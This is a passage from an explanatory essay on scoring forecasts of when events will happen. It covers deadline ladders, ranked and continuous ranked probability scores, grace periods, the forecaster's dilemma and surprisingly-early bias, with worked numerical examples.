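| Enthusiast | 80%: 0.6400 | 90%: 0.0100 | 95%: 0.0025 | 97%: 0.0009 | 98%: 0.0004 | 0.131 |
| Uncertain forecaster | 20%: 0.0400 | 40%: 0.3600 | 55%: 0.2025 | 65%: 0.1225 | 75%: 0.0625 | 0.158 |
| Sceptic | 2%: 0.0004 | 5%: 0.9025 | 8%: 0.8464 | 10%: 0.8100 | 12%: 0.7744 | 0.667 |

On the 2025 deadline alone, the sceptic's Brier score is far better than the enthusiast's (0.0004 against 0.64, where lower is better). But the sceptic thought the event would probably not happen in the 2020s, and it happened within weeks after the deadline. When scores are averaged over the whole ladder of deadlines, the enthusiast does best, slightly ahead of the uncertain forecaster, and the sceptic does much worse than both.

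Averaging keeps the score proper. The expected penalty at each deadline is lowest when forecasters report the probability they believe for that date, so the expected average is lowest when they do so for all five. The only new requirement is that the probabilities never fall from one deadline to the next, since anything that has happened by 2026 has also happened by 2027.

The ladder spreads the penalty for a late event across five questions. If the event slips from 31 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, only one of the five answers changes, so the enthusiast's average score rises by 0.12, instead of the 0.60 it would rise with a single question. Each further year of delay raises the average again.

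| Event happens in | Enthusiast | Uncertain forecaster | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 0.011 | 0.278 | 0.859 |
| 2026 | 0.131 | 0.158 | 0.667 |
| 2027 | 0.291 | 0.118 | 0.487 |
| 2028 | 0.471 | 0.138 | 0.319 |
| 2029 | 0.659 | 0.198 | 0.159 |
| After 2029, or never | 0.851 | 0.298 | 0.007 |

### The ranked probability score

The average over a ladder is an established score under another name. E. S. Epstein published the ranked probability score in 1969 for weather forecasts whose possible outcomes come in a natural order. With K ordered outcomes,

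ranked probability score = (1/(K − 1)) × Σ (F_k − O_k)²,

where the sum runs over the first K − 1 outcomes. F_k is the stated probability of outcome k or any earlier one, and O_k is 1 if the actual outcome was among them and 0 if not. Five deadlines divide the future into six periods, the last being "after 2029, or never", so K is 6 and the formula gives the averages in the tables. *Reliable Conformal Prediction for Ordinal Classification Using the Ranked Probability Score* (2026) describes it as the Brier score applied to cumulative probabilities. With only two outcomes it is the ordinary Brier score. Some authors leave out the division by K − 1, so their figures are larger.

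Using running totals makes the score depend on how far the forecast date was from the actual date. The original Brier formula, applied to the six periods separately, would give the enthusiast the same penalty for putting 80% on 2025 as for putting 80% on 2029. On its 0-to-2 scale, the uncertain forecaster would have the best score, 0.79, followed by the enthusiast with 1.45 and the sceptic with 1.72.

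For a forecaster who is certain of one year, the ranked probability score grows in proportion to the error, so the penalty for being four years out is four times the penalty for being one year out. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) notes that some users may prefer a penalty that grows with the square of the distance, and describes a variant that squares the total distance. For dates, this would bring back the linear score's fault of rewarding false certainty. A forecaster who thinks three successive years equally likely would expect a squared distance of 0.81 from saying so, but only 0.67 from claiming to be certain of the middle year.

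### Every possible deadline

Annual deadlines such as 31 December are chosen for convenience, not because of anything about the event. Matheson and Winkler (1973), in *The Elicitation of Continuous Probability Distributions*, addressed this problem for any uncertain quantity. If a judge scores the forecast at a single cut-off, forecasters still get their best expected score by reporting what they believe, but the result depends heavily on an arbitrary choice. Drawing the cut-off at random would give them the same incentive. Matheson and Winkler preferred to score the forecast at every cut-off and add up the results.

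Statisticians call the outcome the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. For dates it is

CRPS = ∫ (F(t) − O(t))² dt,

where F(t) is the stated probability that the event has happened by time t, and O(t) is 0 before the event and 1 from then on. This is the Brier score summed over every possible deadline, and the answer comes out in units of time. If a forecaster names a single date with complete certainty, the CRPS is simply the gap between that date and the event, as Waghmare and Ziegel point out. Someone who was sure of 1 January 2025 and saw the event on 1 January 2026 scores one year.

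The three ladders give no probabilities between deadlines, so calculating a CRPS for them requires an assumption. Here, each forecaster's probability starts at zero at the beginning of 2025 and rises steadily between deadlines. If the event comes on 1 January 2026 and scoring stops at the end of 2029, the enthusiast scores 0.24 years, the uncertain forecaster 1.04 and the sceptic 3.43. The enthusiast's lead is wider than it was under the annual ladder, which penalised the enthusiast as if the probability had been 80% throughout 2025, rather than reaching that level only on the last day.

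The CRPS also distinguishes between dates within the same year, which the annual ladder treats as equal. The enthusiast wins on the ladder if the event happens at any time in 2026, but under the same assumptions wins on the CRPS only if it happens before about mid-September. After that, the uncertain forecaster scores better.

The CRPS needs a final date when the event may never happen. Without one, a 10% chance of "never" adds 0.01 to the score for every year after the event has happened, so the total grows without limit. Waghmare and Ziegel state the general condition that the forecast must have a finite average. *Proper Scoring Rules for Survival Analysis* (2023) extends the ranked probability score to records in which some events are still pending.

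### Scoring only the year in which it happened

Under the logarithmic score, the uncertain forecaster comes first instead. A judge divides the future into periods and takes the natural logarithm of the probability each forecaster gave to the period in which the event occurred. Subtracting each forecaster's 2025 figure from their 2026 figure gives the probabilities for 2026 alone: 10% for the enthusiast, 3% for the sceptic and 20% for the uncertain forecaster. Their scores are −2.30, −3.51 and −1.61 respectively, and the highest score is best.

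The logarithmic score does not depend on where the enthusiast put the other 90%. A fourth forecaster might give 10% to 2026, 2% to each of the other four years and 82% to "after 2029, or never". This forecaster would get the same logarithmic score as the enthusiast, −2.30, but a ladder score of 0.578, compared with the enthusiast's 0.131.

The logarithmic score also changes abruptly at the edge of each period. If the judge had used two-year periods, the event would have fallen in 2025–26, to which the enthusiast gave 90%, the uncertain forecaster 40% and the sceptic 5%. The enthusiast would have come first by a wide margin.

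Statisticians call a score local if it depends only on the probability given to what happened, and sensitive to distance if it gives credit for probability placed on nearby outcomes. They have disagreed about which is better since at least the 1970s. Allan Murphy recommended using the distance-sensitive ranked probability score, at least alongside the Brier score, whenever the outcomes have an order. José Bernardo argued in 1979 that a scientist's final conclusions should be judged only by the probability placed in a small interval around the true value.

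The recent argument has been about football forecasts, for which Constantinou and Fenton recommended the ranked probability score in 2012 because a draw lies between a home win and an away win. In their most contentious example, the home side wins. One forecast gave 57% to a home win, 33% to a draw and 10% to an away win, and the other gave 60%, 20% and 20%. Constantinou and Fenton prefer the first because it gave less probability to an away win, and it also gets the better ranked probability score, 0.097 against 0.100 (lower is better). The second gets the better logarithmic score because it gave more probability to the home win.

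Wheatcroft (2019), in *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of football matches*, replies that one result cannot show which forecast was better, because that depends on the true probabilities. If a home win had been certain, the ranked probability score would still have favoured the forecast that gave it a lower probability, because that forecast put more probability on a draw, which could not have happened. Moving just three percentage points from the draw to the away win in the first forecast is also enough to reverse the ranking.

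Wheatcroft then tested how many matches it takes for each score to rank the better forecaster first. He turned bookmakers' odds on 39,343 matches into probabilities, simulated match results from them, and compared a forecaster who always stated those probabilities with one who stated slightly different ones. For a given number of matches, the logarithmic score was generally the most likely to rank the first forecaster higher. When the second forecaster's errors were small, the ranked probability score was the least likely to do so, behind even the ordinary Brier score.

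This is good evidence for local scoring when one of the candidates may have the right probabilities. Forecasters of wars or new technologies are far from having them, and Wheatcroft does not settle how to choose between two imperfect forecasters.

Another of Wheatcroft's replies supports the ladder. Constantinou and Fenton had imagined a gambler who bets against an away win and therefore wants the home win and the draw treated as one outcome. Wheatcroft answers that the gambler should turn the forecast into a yes/no forecast of whether that bet wins and score it separately. A ladder does this for dates by scoring "by the end of 2026", "by the end of 2027" and so on as separate yes/no forecasts. The appropriate kind of score depends on the decisions people will base on the forecast. A city planning a flood wall needs to know how likely a flood is by each date on which the wall could be finished.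 An insurer selling a policy that covers only 2026 needs the probability for that year, because the policy would not pay for a flood in January 2027 any more than for one in 2040.

### Closeness to the truth

Philosophers have a more general version of this dispute, about "truthlikeness", the idea that some false beliefs are closer to the truth than others. Oddie's *What Accuracy Could Not Be* discusses an example from James Joyce, a philosopher of probability. Copernicus held that the Earth's orbit is a circle, and Kepler that it is an ellipse. Both were wrong, because the pull of the Moon and the other planets disturbs the orbit slightly, but Kepler was obviously closer to the truth.

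Joyce suspected that ordinary accuracy could explain this, because Kepler would also have held many more true beliefs about related matters. But counting true beliefs doesn't explain it. Suppose the event happens in 2026, and one person was certain of 2025 while another was certain of 2029. The first was right that it would happen by 2027. The second was right that it would not happen in 2025, and that it would happen in either 2026 or 2029. Across all possible statements that the event will happen in one of a given set of years, the two are right equally often. Being one year out is therefore better than being three years out only if some statements count for more than others.

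A deadline ladder gives equal weight to every statement of the form "by the end of year X" and none to other statements. Schoenfield's *Accuracy and Verisimilitude* (2022) studies the same construction, using the number of planets instead of the year, and shows how far it captures closeness. If two forecasts are identical except that they swap the probabilities of two years, both later than the event or both earlier, the forecast that gives the larger probability to the nearer year always scores better.

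Oddie thinks that no such construction can succeed. One of his requirements is that moving all of a forecaster's probability onto the nearest of the wrong answers should never make the forecast less accurate. Suppose the event happens in 2027. One forecaster was certain of 2026, and another gave 50% to 2026 and 50% to 2028. Both put all their probability exactly one year from the truth, so by Oddie's principle the first should do at least as well as the second. On an annual ladder, the first is completely wrong at the end-of-2026 deadline, for a penalty of 1. The second is half wrong at the end-of-2026 and end-of-2027 deadlines, for a penalty of 0.25 each and a total of 0.5. The second forecaster therefore does better, contrary to Oddie's principle.

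Propriety itself causes the conflict. Oddie proves that under any proper score with a few standard features, including a limit on the penalty, a 50% forecast must receive less than half the maximum penalty. Two 50% forecasts therefore receive a smaller total penalty than one completely wrong forecast. He also shows that no choice of weights removes the conflict.

Schoenfield accepts the proof but rejects the principle as too strong. She thinks the second forecaster did better, because spreading probability over the possible errors also has value. Dunn had already argued that such spreading matters, and Schoenfield adds a practical reason. Someone who gives probability x to a false statement and has to bet on it at randomly chosen odds loses x²/2 on average. In the example, the certain forecaster loses an average of 0.5 from bets on the two deadlines, and the divided one loses 0.25. The ladder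 score is exactly twice these losses, so it measures how much a forecaster would lose by betting on every deadline without knowing the odds in advance.

This seems the better side of the argument for judging forecasts of dates, but Schoenfield points out an odd consequence. Put into years, her example is a forecaster who gives 91% to 2025, 1% to 2026, 3% to 2028 and 5% to 2029, for an event that happens in 2027. Moving four percentage points from 2029 to 2026 brings them a year closer to the correct date. Yet the average score over the four deadlines from 2025 to 2028 worsens from 0.421 to 0.438, because the forecast already put most of its probability on dates that were too early and the move adds more.

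Using the linear score at each deadline would avoid this. Its sum over the ladder equals the average distance in years between the forecast's dates and the event, so a closer forecast always scores better. But the linear score is improper. *Forecast evaluation II* (Thorarinsdottir, 2021) explains that the median is the single value that minimizes expected absolute error, so a forecaster facing the linear score would do best to claim certainty about the median date.

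The CRPS can be seen as a repair of this average distance. Waghmare and Ziegel give a second formula for it:

CRPS = E|T − t| − ½ E|T − T′|.

Here t is the date of the event, T and T′ are two dates drawn independently from the forecast, and E means the average. The first term is the average distance between the forecast date and the event. The second subtracts half the average gap between the two draws, which restores the forecaster's incentive to report honestly. For the forecaster divided between 2026 and 2028, the average distance is one year. The two draws are two years apart half the time, so the average gap is also one year, and the score is half a year.

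Philosophers still disagree about how to assess accuracy. Mărginean (2026), in *Epistemic Vindication, Truthlikeness and Credence*, defends a unified account of truthlikeness and Brier accuracy, while Douven, in *Scoring in Context*, argues that how probabilities should be assessed depends heavily on context. Schoenfield similarly says that context affects which statements should count. For example, a host setting out chairs cares whether at most fifteen guests will come, while a host planning a game for pairs cares whether the number is even. For the game, thirteen guests is closer to fifteen than fourteen is, because thirteen and fifteen are both odd.

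### Choosing the deadlines

A ladder score depends on which deadlines it includes. Given three forecasts of the same event, each one can win under a different set of deadlines. The judge therefore has to fix the deadlines before the outcome is known.

| Deadlines scored | Enthusiast | Uncertain forecaster | Sceptic | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 only | 0.640 | 0.040 | 0.0004 | Sceptic |
| 2025 and 2026 | 0.325 | 0.200 | 0.451 | Uncertain forecaster |
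| 2025, 2027 and 2029 | 0.214 | 0.102 | 0.540 | Uncertain forecaster |
| Every year, 2025 to 2028 | 0.163 | 0.181 | 0.640 | Enthusiast |
| Every year, 2025 to 2029 | 0.131 | 0.158 | 0.667 | Enthusiast |

Anyone who chooses the deadlines in 2026 already knows what happened, and can therefore choose the winner. If nobody fixed the deadlines in advance, it is more honest to calculate the score for several reasonable ladders of deadlines. Removing a year or two from the ladder reverses the order of the enthusiast and the uncertain forecaster, so this event gives little reason to prefer one to the other. The sceptic comes last on every ladder with more than one deadline, so that result is much more reliable.

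Adding later deadlines helps the enthusiast because the event has already happened by then and high probabilities are barely penalised. But a ladder should still extend well past the dates in dispute, because ending it too early can favour a sceptic. If the event had happened in 2029, the sceptic would have won with a score of 0.159, despite giving that year only a 2% chance. The event would not yet have happened at four of the five deadlines, and the ladder would have ended before the sceptic's low probabilities for the 2030s were scored.

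Equal weights are also a choice. Matheson and Winkler allow the judge to weight some cut-offs more heavily, which encourages forecasters to take more care over those dates. The score stays proper as long as the weights don't depend on the outcome. Schoenfield shows that if every span of years, such as "between 2026 and 2028", is counted as well as every deadline, the closer forecast doesn't always score better, because years in the middle of the range belong to more spans than years at the ends. If the event happens in the first of four years, someone who was certain of the third gets the same score as someone who was certain of the fourth, even though the third is closer.

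When a record covers many events, the judge should first average the scores within each event's ladder of deadlines, then average across events. Otherwise an event with twenty deadlines would count four times as much as one with five, although each happened only once.

These methods require several probabilities from each forecaster, but many forecasters give only a date. Suppose a commentator wrote "it will happen in 2025" and the event came in 2026. If we treat the commentator as certain of 2025, the forecast scores 0.2 on the five-year ladder, much better than the sceptic's score. But the commentator might have meant that 2025 was the most likely year, or that the event had an even chance of happening by the end of 2025. Thorarinsdottir quotes a warning by Engelberg, Manski and Williams that forecasters asked for a single figure, without guidance, may report different features of their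 beliefs. If a judge turns the commentator's date into a probability distribution, the score therefore depends partly on the distribution the judge chose. It is safer to record the error itself, in months or years, which is also the CRPS of a forecaster who was certain of the exact date.

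## Can a grace period give fair credit for a near miss in time?

A deadline ladder needs several probabilities, but many records contain only one prediction with one deadline. In that case, a judge may allow a grace period, which is extra time after the deadline during which a late event still earns credit. If someone predicts a recession by the end of 2025 and it begins in February 2026, it seems harsh to grade the prediction as if no recession had happened. But a grace period also raises the success rate of people who are only guessing.

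### The double penalty

Weather forecasters face the same problem with location. The simplest way to check a storm forecast is to compare it with the radar image in each small square of the map. *Skillful Thunderstorm Forecasts Learned Directly from Observations* (Pathak, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a storm that appears 10 km from its predicted position. The square where the forecast put the storm counts as a false alarm, and the square where it appeared counts as a miss. Meteorologists call this the double penalty. A forecaster who predicts no storm at all then does better than one who predicts it slightly out of place, as *A Dataset of One-Dimensional Idealized Probabilistic Fields* (Skok and Pic, 2026) points out.

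*Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation* (2024) notes that a shift in time has the same effect. Suppose a judge asks about each year separately, and a recession begins in 2026. One forecaster was certain it would begin in 2025, and another was certain it would begin in neither year. The first is wrong about both years and the second about only one, so their total Brier penalties are 2 and 1. A deadline ladder avoids this because its questions are cumulative. The first forecaster is wrong only at the end-of-2025 deadline, while the second is wrong at every deadline from 2026 until the date they expected a recession.

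### Neighbourhood verification

Meteorologists usually deal with the double penalty by checking whether a storm occurred near the predicted place. Pathak and colleagues tested StormScope this way. StormScope is an AI system that predicts thunderstorms over the United States a few hours ahead. The method has four steps.

1. On the forecast map and on the radar map, mark every square, about 3 km wide, where the radar echo reaches a chosen strength.
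2. Around each marked square, mark the whole block of 11 by 11 squares (about 33 km across) centred on it.
3. Compare the two enlarged maps. A square marked on both is a hit, one marked only on the forecast is a false alarm, and one marked only on the radar map is a miss.
4. Divide the hits by the sum of hits, false alarms and misses. A perfect forecast scores 1.

Suppose a storm fills one square and appears three squares east of its predicted position. The forecast scores 0 without the enlargement. With it, the predicted and actual storms each cover 121 squares and overlap in 88, which gives 88 hits, 33 false alarms, 33 misses and a score of 0.57. The score falls as the distance between the two positions grows, and reaches 0 at 11 squares.

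Pathak and colleagues also ran a test with a time window for storms that had not yet formed when the forecast began. A predicted storm counts as a hit only if it is close enough to a real one and the two form within 10 minutes of each other. If the gap is longer, the forecast again counts as both a false alarm and a miss.

Scoring over a neighbourhood removes the double penalty only when the forecast is off by less than the neighbourhood's size, and *Investigating How the Fractions Skill Score and Brier Divergence Skill Score Reflect Forecast Error* (2026) notes that different neighbourhood scores may differ in how well they do this. The method also ignores detail inside the neighbourhood. NowcastNet scored slightly better than its rival StormScope for moderate and heavy rain, although in case studies it broke extreme storms into fragments that looked little like the real ones.

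### What a grace period is worth to someone who knows nothing

Suppose a recession has a 15% chance of beginning in any year, whatever happened in earlier years. Someone with no information predicts "a recession within a year". With g years of grace, the prediction fails only if no recession begins in g + 1 years, so it succeeds with probability 1 − 0.85^(g + 1).

| Years of grace | Chance that the prediction succeeds |
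|---|---|
| 0 | 15% |
| 1 | 28% |
| 2 | 39% |
| 5 | 62% |
| 10 | 83% |
| No limit | 100% |

A two-year grace period more than doubles the empty prediction's chance of success. With no time limit, the prediction can't fail, because a recession will come eventually.

A grace period also distorts the scores of people who state probabilities. A well-informed forecaster who gives 15% for the coming year expects a Brier score of 0.128, against 0.330 for an alarmist who says 60%. If the judge adds two years of grace, the event's chance rises to 39%, and the expected scores become 0.293 for the well-informed forecaster and 0.283 for the alarmist. The alarmist now does better because the judge is scoring one-year forecasts as if they were three-year forecasts. Forecasters who know about the grace period in advance can report 39%, but then the judge might as well set a three-year deadline.

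### Fixing the window and the baseline

A judge who wants to allow a grace period should fix its length before knowing the outcome, because a window chosen afterwards can always be made just long enough to include the event. For earthquake prediction, *Models and Measures of Statistical Physics and Sociophysics for Fracture Mechanics* (2026) similarly recommends choosing alarm thresholds before the evaluation, using suitable baselines and measuring performance on independent data.

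The same grace period must also apply to the baseline. Suppose 8 of a commentator's 20 predictions of "a recession within a year" come true once the judge allows two more years. Under the same rule, predictions made at random times would have succeeded 39% of the time, so the commentator's 40% success rate is barely better than chance. Comparing it with the one-year base rate of 15% would make it look much more impressive than it is.

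A constant rate is a poor baseline for events that come in clusters. Luen and Stark (2008) demonstrated this in *Testing earthquake predictions* with a simple rule. Whenever an earthquake of magnitude 5.5 or more occurs, the rule predicts another at least as large within 21 days and 50 km. Applied to the world's earthquakes from 2000 to 2004, it correctly predicted about 5% of them. Luen and Stark then shuffled the dates of the earthquakes at random many times, and the rule did as well on fewer than one shuffled record in a thousand. The rule would therefore have passed a standard significance test for skill, though it uses only the well-known tendency of earthquakes to cluster. Luen and Stark conclude that a judge should leave the real record as it is and compare a forecaster with simple rules of this kind. They say the same applies to weather, where a meteorologist who can't beat "if it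 rains today, predict rain tomorrow" adds little.

Predictions that something will not happen need the same treatment. Suppose Anna predicts a recession by the end of 2025, Ben predicts that there won't be one by then, and it begins in February 2026. By the original deadline, Ben is right. If the judge gives Anna credit for a near miss and leaves Ben's grade alone, two contradictory predictions both count as correct. If the judge marks Ben wrong instead, the judge is grading him on 2026, which his prediction didn't cover. It's fairer to keep the original grades and report the near miss separately. The judge should also report near misses when the error runs the other way. If the recession had begun in November 2025, Ben would have been wrong by about as much as Anna was.

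### Counting the time spent under warning

A longer grace period keeps each warning in force for longer. Seismologists have a way of charging for this, the Molchan diagram, which plots the share of events that a forecaster missed against the share of time spent under warning. The seismologist George Molchan sets out its theory in *Space-Time Earthquake Prediction* (2008). Someone who never warns misses every event and spends no time under warning. Someone who warns constantly misses nothing and spends all of it. Warning at random gives a point on the straight line between these two, because warnings that cover 30% of the time will catch about 30% of events by luck. Skill appears as distance below that line, which we can measure as

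1 − (share of events missed) − (share of time under warning).

Suppose a country has six recessions in 40 years, in line with the 15% base rate. A forecaster issues eight one-year warnings, and three of the recessions begin during them. A two-year grace period extends each warning to three years, and five of the recessions now begin during the warnings.

| Forecaster | Time under warning | Recessions missed | Skill |
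|---|---|---|---|
| Eight warnings, no grace | 20% | 3 of 6 | 0.30 |
| Eight warnings, two years of grace | 60% | 1 of 6 | 0.23 |
| Warns every year | 100% | 0 of 6 | 0 |
| Never warns | 0% | 6 of 6 | 0 |

The grace period adds two successes but lowers the measured skill. Random warnings covering 60% of the time would have caught 3.6 recessions on average, so the forecaster's five are 1.4 more than expected by chance, compared with 1.8 more for the original three. With only six recessions, the drop in score from 0.30 to 0.23 could easily be due to chance, and Molchan warns that such scores are unstable when there are few events.

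For predictions that name a place as well as a time, the judge also has to decide how much each place counts. A warning is more likely to succeed by luck in a region with frequent earthquakes than in a quiet one. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence and Geophysical Insights for Earthquake Forecasting* (2025) describes a version that weights each area by its past rate of earthquakes. Without such weights, a forecaster could appear skilful just by warning about Japan more often than about Germany.

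### Partial credit for dating recessions

A judge can reduce credit gradually as the timing error grows, instead of giving full credit inside a window and none outside it. The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), which dates American recessions, published an early attempt. Fels (1968), in *1948–61*, scored business publications on how well they dated the eight peaks and troughs of the American economy in those years. A date within one month of the NBER's own earned 100 points, an error of two months earned 75, three months 50, four months 25, and anything larger zero.

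Fels also penalised vagueness, deducting 12½ points for each month by which a predicted period exceeded three months. The NBER dated one peak to May 1960. A forecast of a peak in March to May 1960 would have earned 100 points, and a forecast of a peak in the first half of the year only 50. The deduction stops forecasters from in effect giving themselves a grace period by predicting a long range of months.

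The scores were low, especially for peaks, where recessions begin. Eight publications with complete records averaged 10 points at peaks and 37½ at troughs, and 84% of the peak scores for all ten publications were zero. Across peaks and troughs together, half of all scores were zero because the publication had given no date, and another 10% because it had given a poor one. Leaving out the publications that gave no date would have made the rest look too good, since people often stay silent because they don't know. Fels therefore put the fair assessment somewhere between counting silence as zero and leaving it out.

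A more serious weakness is that the scheme covered only the ten months around each real turning point, from three months before to six months after. Someone who announced every month that the turn was happening that month would have earned 50, 75, 100, 100, 100, 75, 50, 25, 0 and 0 points, an average of 57½. The best of the eight publications averaged 52. The same announcements would have been wrong in nearly all the other months of the period, which the scheme didn't count.

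### How skill rises with tolerance

*An early warning indicator for atmospheric blocking events using transfer operators* (Tantet, van der Burgt and Dijkstra, 2015) shows how the choice of tolerance affects a measured skill score. Blocking occurs when an area of high pressure stays in place and interrupts the usual west-to-east flow of weather. The paper describes a warning system for a simplified computer model of the atmosphere, tested on 11,759 occasions when the simulated weather left its normal pattern, of which 1,993 ended in blocking.

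Each alarm named a day and counted as a hit only if blocking began within a set number of days of it, the tolerance. An alarm that named too early a day counted as a second type of false alarm, and one that named too late a day counted as a second type of miss. The skill score was the share of blocking events that were hits, minus the share of other occasions that produced an alarm. The score rose as the tolerance increased and was highest with infinite tolerance, when the date no longer mattered.

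Widening the tolerance could only raise the score or leave it unchanged. It turns some mistimed alarms into hits, while the penalty counts only alarms that no blocking followed, and their number doesn't depend on the tolerance. Even a system that raised alarms at random would improve from a negative score to zero. The higher scores are therefore not evidence that the warnings had become more useful. A fair test would compare the system with random alarms at each tolerance.

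Tantet and colleagues also reported how much notice the alarms gave, because a correct alarm one day ahead is of little use. The average notice was about two weeks when the system raised an alarm at an estimated 30% chance of blocking, and about one week at 45%. Skill peaked at a threshold of around 50%, so users who wanted more notice had to accept less accurate warnings.

### The forecaster's dilemma

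Fels scored forecasters only around real turning points, and the public does something similar when, after a disaster, it looks for people who predicted it. In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) show that under this practice "always predicting calamity becomes a worthwhile strategy".

If a judge scores yes/no forecasts of a disaster only when the disaster happens, a forecast of probability q always receives the penalty (1 − q)². The best forecast is then always 100%, however unlikely the disaster was. The Brier score is proper only if the judge also scores the cases in which nothing happened.

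Lerch and colleagues demonstrated the effect for quantities with 10,000 simulated cases. Each outcome varied randomly around a centre that changed from case to case. One forecaster knew the centre and predicted it. Another always predicted the long-run average of zero. The "extremist" knew the centre but always predicted 2.5 above it. The table gives their average squared errors, where lower is better.

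| Forecaster | All cases | Highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts the centre | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Always predicts zero | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

Although the extremist's error over all cases is ten times that of the best forecaster, the extremist ranks first among the highest outcomes. This effect depends on how predictable the outcomes are. When the centre determined most of the outcome, the best forecaster won even among the extremes, but wars, crashes and earthquakes are not that predictable.

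The 2009 earthquake in L'Aquila killed 309 people. In 2012, an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter over the failure to warn the public, and the Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015. A court that looked only at the week of the earthquake would have had no reason to convict a seismologist who had warned of one every week for years.

Judges who care most about disasters can still take the other cases into account. Lerch and colleagues recommend a version of the CRPS that gives extra weight to extreme thresholds instead of extreme outcomes. It measures how probable the forecaster thought an extreme result was in every case, including the quiet ones. On the simulated cases, with all the weight on the highest thresholds, the extremist again came last by a wide margin (0.575, against 0.018 for the best forecaster). Tichy suggests in *Preventing the Forecaster's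 Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) checking calibration, which groups the record by forecast instead of by outcome. A forecaster who issued confident warnings every year would quickly fail that test.

### People who called the crash

The economist Jerker Denrell and the management professor Christina Fang looked for this effect among real forecasters. In *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010), they argue that correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgment. They support this with a formal model, two laboratory experiments and data from the *Wall Street Journal*'s survey of economists.

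According to a *Boston Globe* article quoted in FT Alphaville's *Why Do We Keep Paying for Econ. Forecasts?* (2011), the survey asked about 50 economists every six months to predict figures such as unemployment and inflation. Denrell and Fang used the predictions from July 2002 to July 2005 and counted an outcome as extreme if it was at least 20% above or below the average prediction. Economists who had correctly predicted more of these outcomes had worse records overall. The economist with the most correct extreme predictions, and the highest proportion of them, "had, by far, the worst forecasting record".

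NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* summarises the explanation. Extreme outcomes are rare, so people who weigh all the evidence seldom predict them. Those who overreact to a single signal predict them often and are occasionally right. Suppose ten out of 100 forecasters predict a crash every year, and each of the other 90 has a one-in-ten chance of predicting any given crash. When a crash comes, about 19 forecasters will have predicted it, and more than half of them will be the ten who predict one every year.

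The *Boston Globe* article's example was Nouriel Roubini, an economist who became famous for warning in 2006 that a housing collapse would spread through the financial system. Two of his later predictions, listed by Econlib, were wrong. In January 2009 he predicted that oil would stay below $40 a barrel all year, but it ended the year near $80. In March 2009 he predicted that the S&P 500 share index would fall below 600 that year, but it closed the year above 1,115. These failures are as selective as the famous success, so judging how good a forecaster he is would require his full record.

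Denrell and Fang's survey evidence is suggestive, but it covers only three years, none of which included an American recession. A large error in an inflation forecast is also different from failing to predict a financial crisis. Forecasters who stay close to the consensus can still miss a crisis because, as FT Alphaville points out, the consensus tends to miss even ordinary recessions. Correctly predicting a crash is some evidence of foresight if the forecaster rarely predicts one, but almost none if they predict one every year.

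### Letting the decision set the tolerance

How much grace is reasonable depends on what people would have done with the forecast. Fels scored early and late dates the same, although he considered lateness the more serious fault for policymakers. In *Bad and good errors*, Guastavino, Piana and Benvenuto (2021) penalized late alarms more than early ones. The penalty for a false alarm immediately before an event is half a point, because the alarm still prompts the right decision. It rises to two-thirds of a point for an alarm two steps before the event, one point for an alarm shortly after it, and two points for an alarm with no event nearby. They compared four sets of alarms that each had 11 hits, 3 misses and 7 false alarms. All four scored 0.65 on an ordinary skill score. Their weighted scores ranged from 0.49 to 0.80, and the highest went to the set whose false alarms mostly came just before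 an event.

These weights suit someone who loses little by preparing early. A family that expects a flood this year can buy barriers for its doors, and they will still work if the flood comes two years later. They won't help if the flood comes a day before they arrive. For this family, a judge could reasonably give a flood warning several years of grace if the flood comes late, and none if it comes before the predicted date.

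The same two-year error may ruin an investor who expects a crash. Suppose he has $50 and sells a borrowed share for $100, planning to buy it back for less after the crash. If the price falls to $60, he makes $40. But he can wait for the crash only as long as his money covers his losses. If the price first rises to $150, he has lost his whole $50, and his lender will probably force him to buy the share back. When the price later falls to $60, he was right about the crash but has no money left to profit from it.

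Molchan's theory gives a rule for less drastic cases, in which each year under warning has a fixed cost. The best policy is to warn whenever the event's current yearly rate exceeds that cost divided by the cost of a missed event. If a year of flood precautions costs $200 and an unprepared flood costs $20,000, a family should take precautions whenever the rate is above 1% a year. If betting on a crash costs an investor $20 a year and missing the crash costs $40, he should bet only when the rate is above 50%. At a rate of 10%, the family is right to prepare and the investor is right to wait, so a judge scoring the same warning for both would need two different windows.

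## What can be scored before the deadline has passed?

Suppose that in 2026 a judge reviews a forecaster's predictions of things that will happen by the end of 2035. Some have already come true, but none can fail until 2035 ends. If the judge grades only the settled predictions, the forecaster gets a perfect record regardless of skill.

Suppose a forecaster gives each of 100 independent events a 50% chance of happening within ten years, and these probabilities are exactly right. If the yearly chance is constant, it is about 6.7% for each event that hasn't happened yet.

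| Years elapsed | Happened | Failed | Share of settled predictions that came true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13 | 0 | 100% |
| 5 | 29 | 0 | 100% |
| 9 | 46 | 0 | 100% |
| 10 | 50 | 50 | 50% |

After two years, a calibration chart of the 13 settled predictions has one point, at a stated probability of 50% and an observed frequency of 100%, so a perfectly calibrated forecaster looks badly underconfident. Someone who said 95% for every event has a Brier score of 0.0025 on those 13, compared with 0.25 for the calibrated forecaster (lower is better). When all 100 predictions are settled, the forecaster who said 95% scores 0.45 and the calibrated one still scores 0.25.

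The distortion is smaller when the record also contains older predictions. If the forecaster had made 100 similar predictions eight years earlier, the record would contain 113 settled predictions, of which 63 came true. That is 56% instead of 50%, a difference that is easy to mistake for slight underconfidence.

### Surprisingly-early bias

Lehmann (2025) named this effect in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*. He simulated 100,000 events, each with its own bell-shaped distribution of possible dates and a randomly chosen deadline, and a forecaster who knew every probability exactly. He then drew the forecaster's calibration chart at ten points in the simulated period. At the first nine, events happened more often than the forecaster had predicted. The chart followed the diagonal only at the end, when every deadline had passed.

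His real example is the set of 30-year earthquake forecasts for California that the US Geological Survey published in 2008. They gave one area less than a 10% chance of an earthquake above magnitude 6.7. In 2019 the Ridgecrest earthquakes struck that area, with magnitudes up to 7.1. The forecasts will look too low if they are checked only against the earthquakes so far, because the areas that have stayed quiet can't be counted as misses until the forecasts end in 2038.

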